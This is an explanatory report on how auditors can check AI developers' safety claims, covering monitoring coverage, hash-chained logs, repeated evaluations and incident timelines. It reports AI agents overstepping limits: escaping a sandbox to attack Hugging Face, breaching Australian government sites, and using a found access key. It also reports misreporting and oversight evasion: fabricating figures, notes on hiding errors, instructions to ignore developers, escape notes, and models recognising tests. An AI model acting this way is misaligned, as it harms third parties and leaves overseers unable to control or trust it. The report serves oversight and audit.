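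METR, an evaluation group, reported in October 2026 that outside testers had found gaps in the monitoring that OpenAI used for its internal agents in July. OpenAI has since expanded that monitoring. According to Help Net Security, the rules OpenAI announced in August cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools, for models of "Sol capability or higher". In November OpenAI described the coverage as "most" internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. An auditor can test a claim of "all" by matching records, but a claim of "most" would be true even if coverage were only 51%. Regular checks also matter because OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered, so a team short of computing power might be tempted to leave some of it out.

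### Tamper-evident logs and repeated experiments

These comparisons depend on nobody having altered the records. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which lets people add records but not edit them. One reason to do this is that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, wrote notes to itself about hiding its errors from the user, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models*.

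A developer can let outsiders detect later changes to its log. A hash function turns any file into a short code, and altering one character of the file produces a completely different code. If each log entry includes the code for the entry before it, changing an old entry means its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The developer could still recalculate all the later codes, so it should send the latest code to an outside body every day. That body would learn nothing about the log's contents, but could later tell whether the developer had rewritten earlier entries. The method does not show that an entry was true when written or that every run has an entry, so the auditor would still need to compare the log with a separate list of runs.

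Repeating an experiment can show whether a developer reported it honestly. DeepMind made this easier by publishing the tests in its safety case on scheming. A checker also needs the same model version, tools, settings and scoring rules, because a change in any of them could explain a different result. If the developer won't share the model, the checker could repeat the work inside a secure computing environment, as Seth and Sankarapu propose for examining a model's internal workings.

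Repeated results will rarely match exactly. Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeded in 12 of 100 attempts at a hacking task, and the checker gets 18 of 100. If nothing had changed between the two tests, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about 23% of the time, so the difference is weak evidence of false reporting. If the results were 120 and 180 out of 1,000, the probability would be about 1 in 6,000. The checker should agree on the number of attempts before starting, because continuing until the results look right would bias the check, just as retesting a valve until it passes would bias an inspection.

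A successful repeat confirms the result, not the conclusion. If the model recognised the test the first time, it may well recognise it again.

### Incidents: what happened, and who knew when

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. California alleges in its complaint that the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted about two and a half days (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The state also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested under strict controls and with constant oversight (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

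The best evidence against the claim of constant oversight is KQED's report that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI. They also cited reports of earlier warnings, including notes from one agent on how to escape OpenAI's controls, and tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected.

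The four kinds of finding from offshore investigations also apply here. A promise of constant oversight was false from the start if no monitor ever covered that environment, but if somebody disconnected a monitor, practice had drifted from the promise. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, which suggests that the safety argument was also wrong. Its remedies included cutting training off from the live internet.

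California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and they are most useful as a record of near misses, not as a count of confirmed attacks. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the office's objection that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about such incidents. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and would keep sharing information, and that every major AI laboratory had faced the same problem.

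An earlier incident took longer to come to light. In June OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites, including a service that reports statistics for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays and worries in Canberra. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the access and for how it had handled its response.

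An investigator would divide those months at the day OpenAI discovered the access. Delay before that day is a weakness in monitoring and delay after it is a weakness in reporting, and the two need different remedies. The investigator would also ask whether OpenAI's safety documents covered the activity, since the models were in internal training and evaluation. The process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released, and to internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. A developer could follow such a document and still have no written commitment that covers a breach during training.

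OpenAI has since started to publish incidents more regularly. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out on 16 September with six reports, and the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc". The dates that Mediafax gives for two of them are useful to a checker:

| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent used an access key it found online, then made up the figures it could not obtain. | 15 May | 10 days later | 124 days after the event |
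| An unreleased Astra model wrote instructions into its own summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages. | 18 July | 22 days later | 60 days after the event |

Both incidents happened before OpenAI announced its 30-minute target for alerts, so they do not breach it, but they do provide a baseline. If OpenAI meets the target in practice, similar incidents in 2027 should be discovered within minutes, and a checker can take the discovery times from the logs.

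In one report, OpenAI's monitors found instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries they checked while GPT-5.6 Sol was training, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. The drop may be a real improvement, but before relying on it, a checker should find out whether the same monitor with the same settings produced both figures, and whether Astra had become better at avoiding words that the monitor would notice.

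### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of departing from its own safety documents, which would breach California's SB 53. Its first allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. In the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity and said it was activating the associated safeguards. The Midas Project argued that this rating also required protections against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

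OpenAI disputed this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous" and said the extra protections were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but it had no definitive test and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity. Fortune (2026) reports that experts questioned the same safeguard again after the Hugging Face attack.

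The first disagreement was about what OpenAI had promised, so no test of the model could have settled it. OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in the report that accompanied the release, too late for anyone outside to object. It could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the rule beforehand, for example: "Before we use any model with a High cybersecurity rating across the company, these four protections must be running." The rule could exempt models that cannot work alone for long, provided it also named the test for that.

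The second allegation, in September, is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law. According to Forlini, the framework committed OpenAI to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for the next three major releases contained no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project points out that this framework has no assessment for loss of control.

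The missing tiers are strong evidence that OpenAI did not publish them, but it may still have assigned them. An auditor could ask for the dated record of each model's tier. If a tier existed before the release, the remaining question would be whether OpenAI had to publish it. If there was no record, OpenAI had skipped a step it had committed to. If the record was dated after the allegation, OpenAI would need a very good explanation.

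Neither allegation has led to a public finding against the company. In February, the Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation. The office sued in November under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and at that time no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken state law. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, Gallagher notes that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model's release.

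Numerical limits make disputes easier to judge, though companies can still argue about which models the limits cover. Gallagher reports that xAI's 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. An auditor could check whether the framework contained such an exception on the day of release.

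### Practice better than the document

AI developers may also do more than their documents show, but the known examples are uncertain. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to running new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google first pointed to its tests of the older model, then said it had run additional tests that confirmed the update was safe.

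If Google did run those tests, its practice was better than its published record. The evidence that it ran them is a spokesperson's statement, and the Midas Project suspects that Google had released a new model without announcing it. Dated test results that named the model version would settle whether Google ran the tests and whether the model was new.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy contained detailed commitments. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Gallagher, this framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. As long as Anthropic followed the voluntary policy, it was doing more than its legal document required, much like the platform crew that tests its valve every month when its safety case requires only one test a year.

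An auditor who checked only the legal document would learn little about Anthropic's actual safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the central commitment of its voluntary policy, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. This did not violate the legal document, which had never included that commitment.
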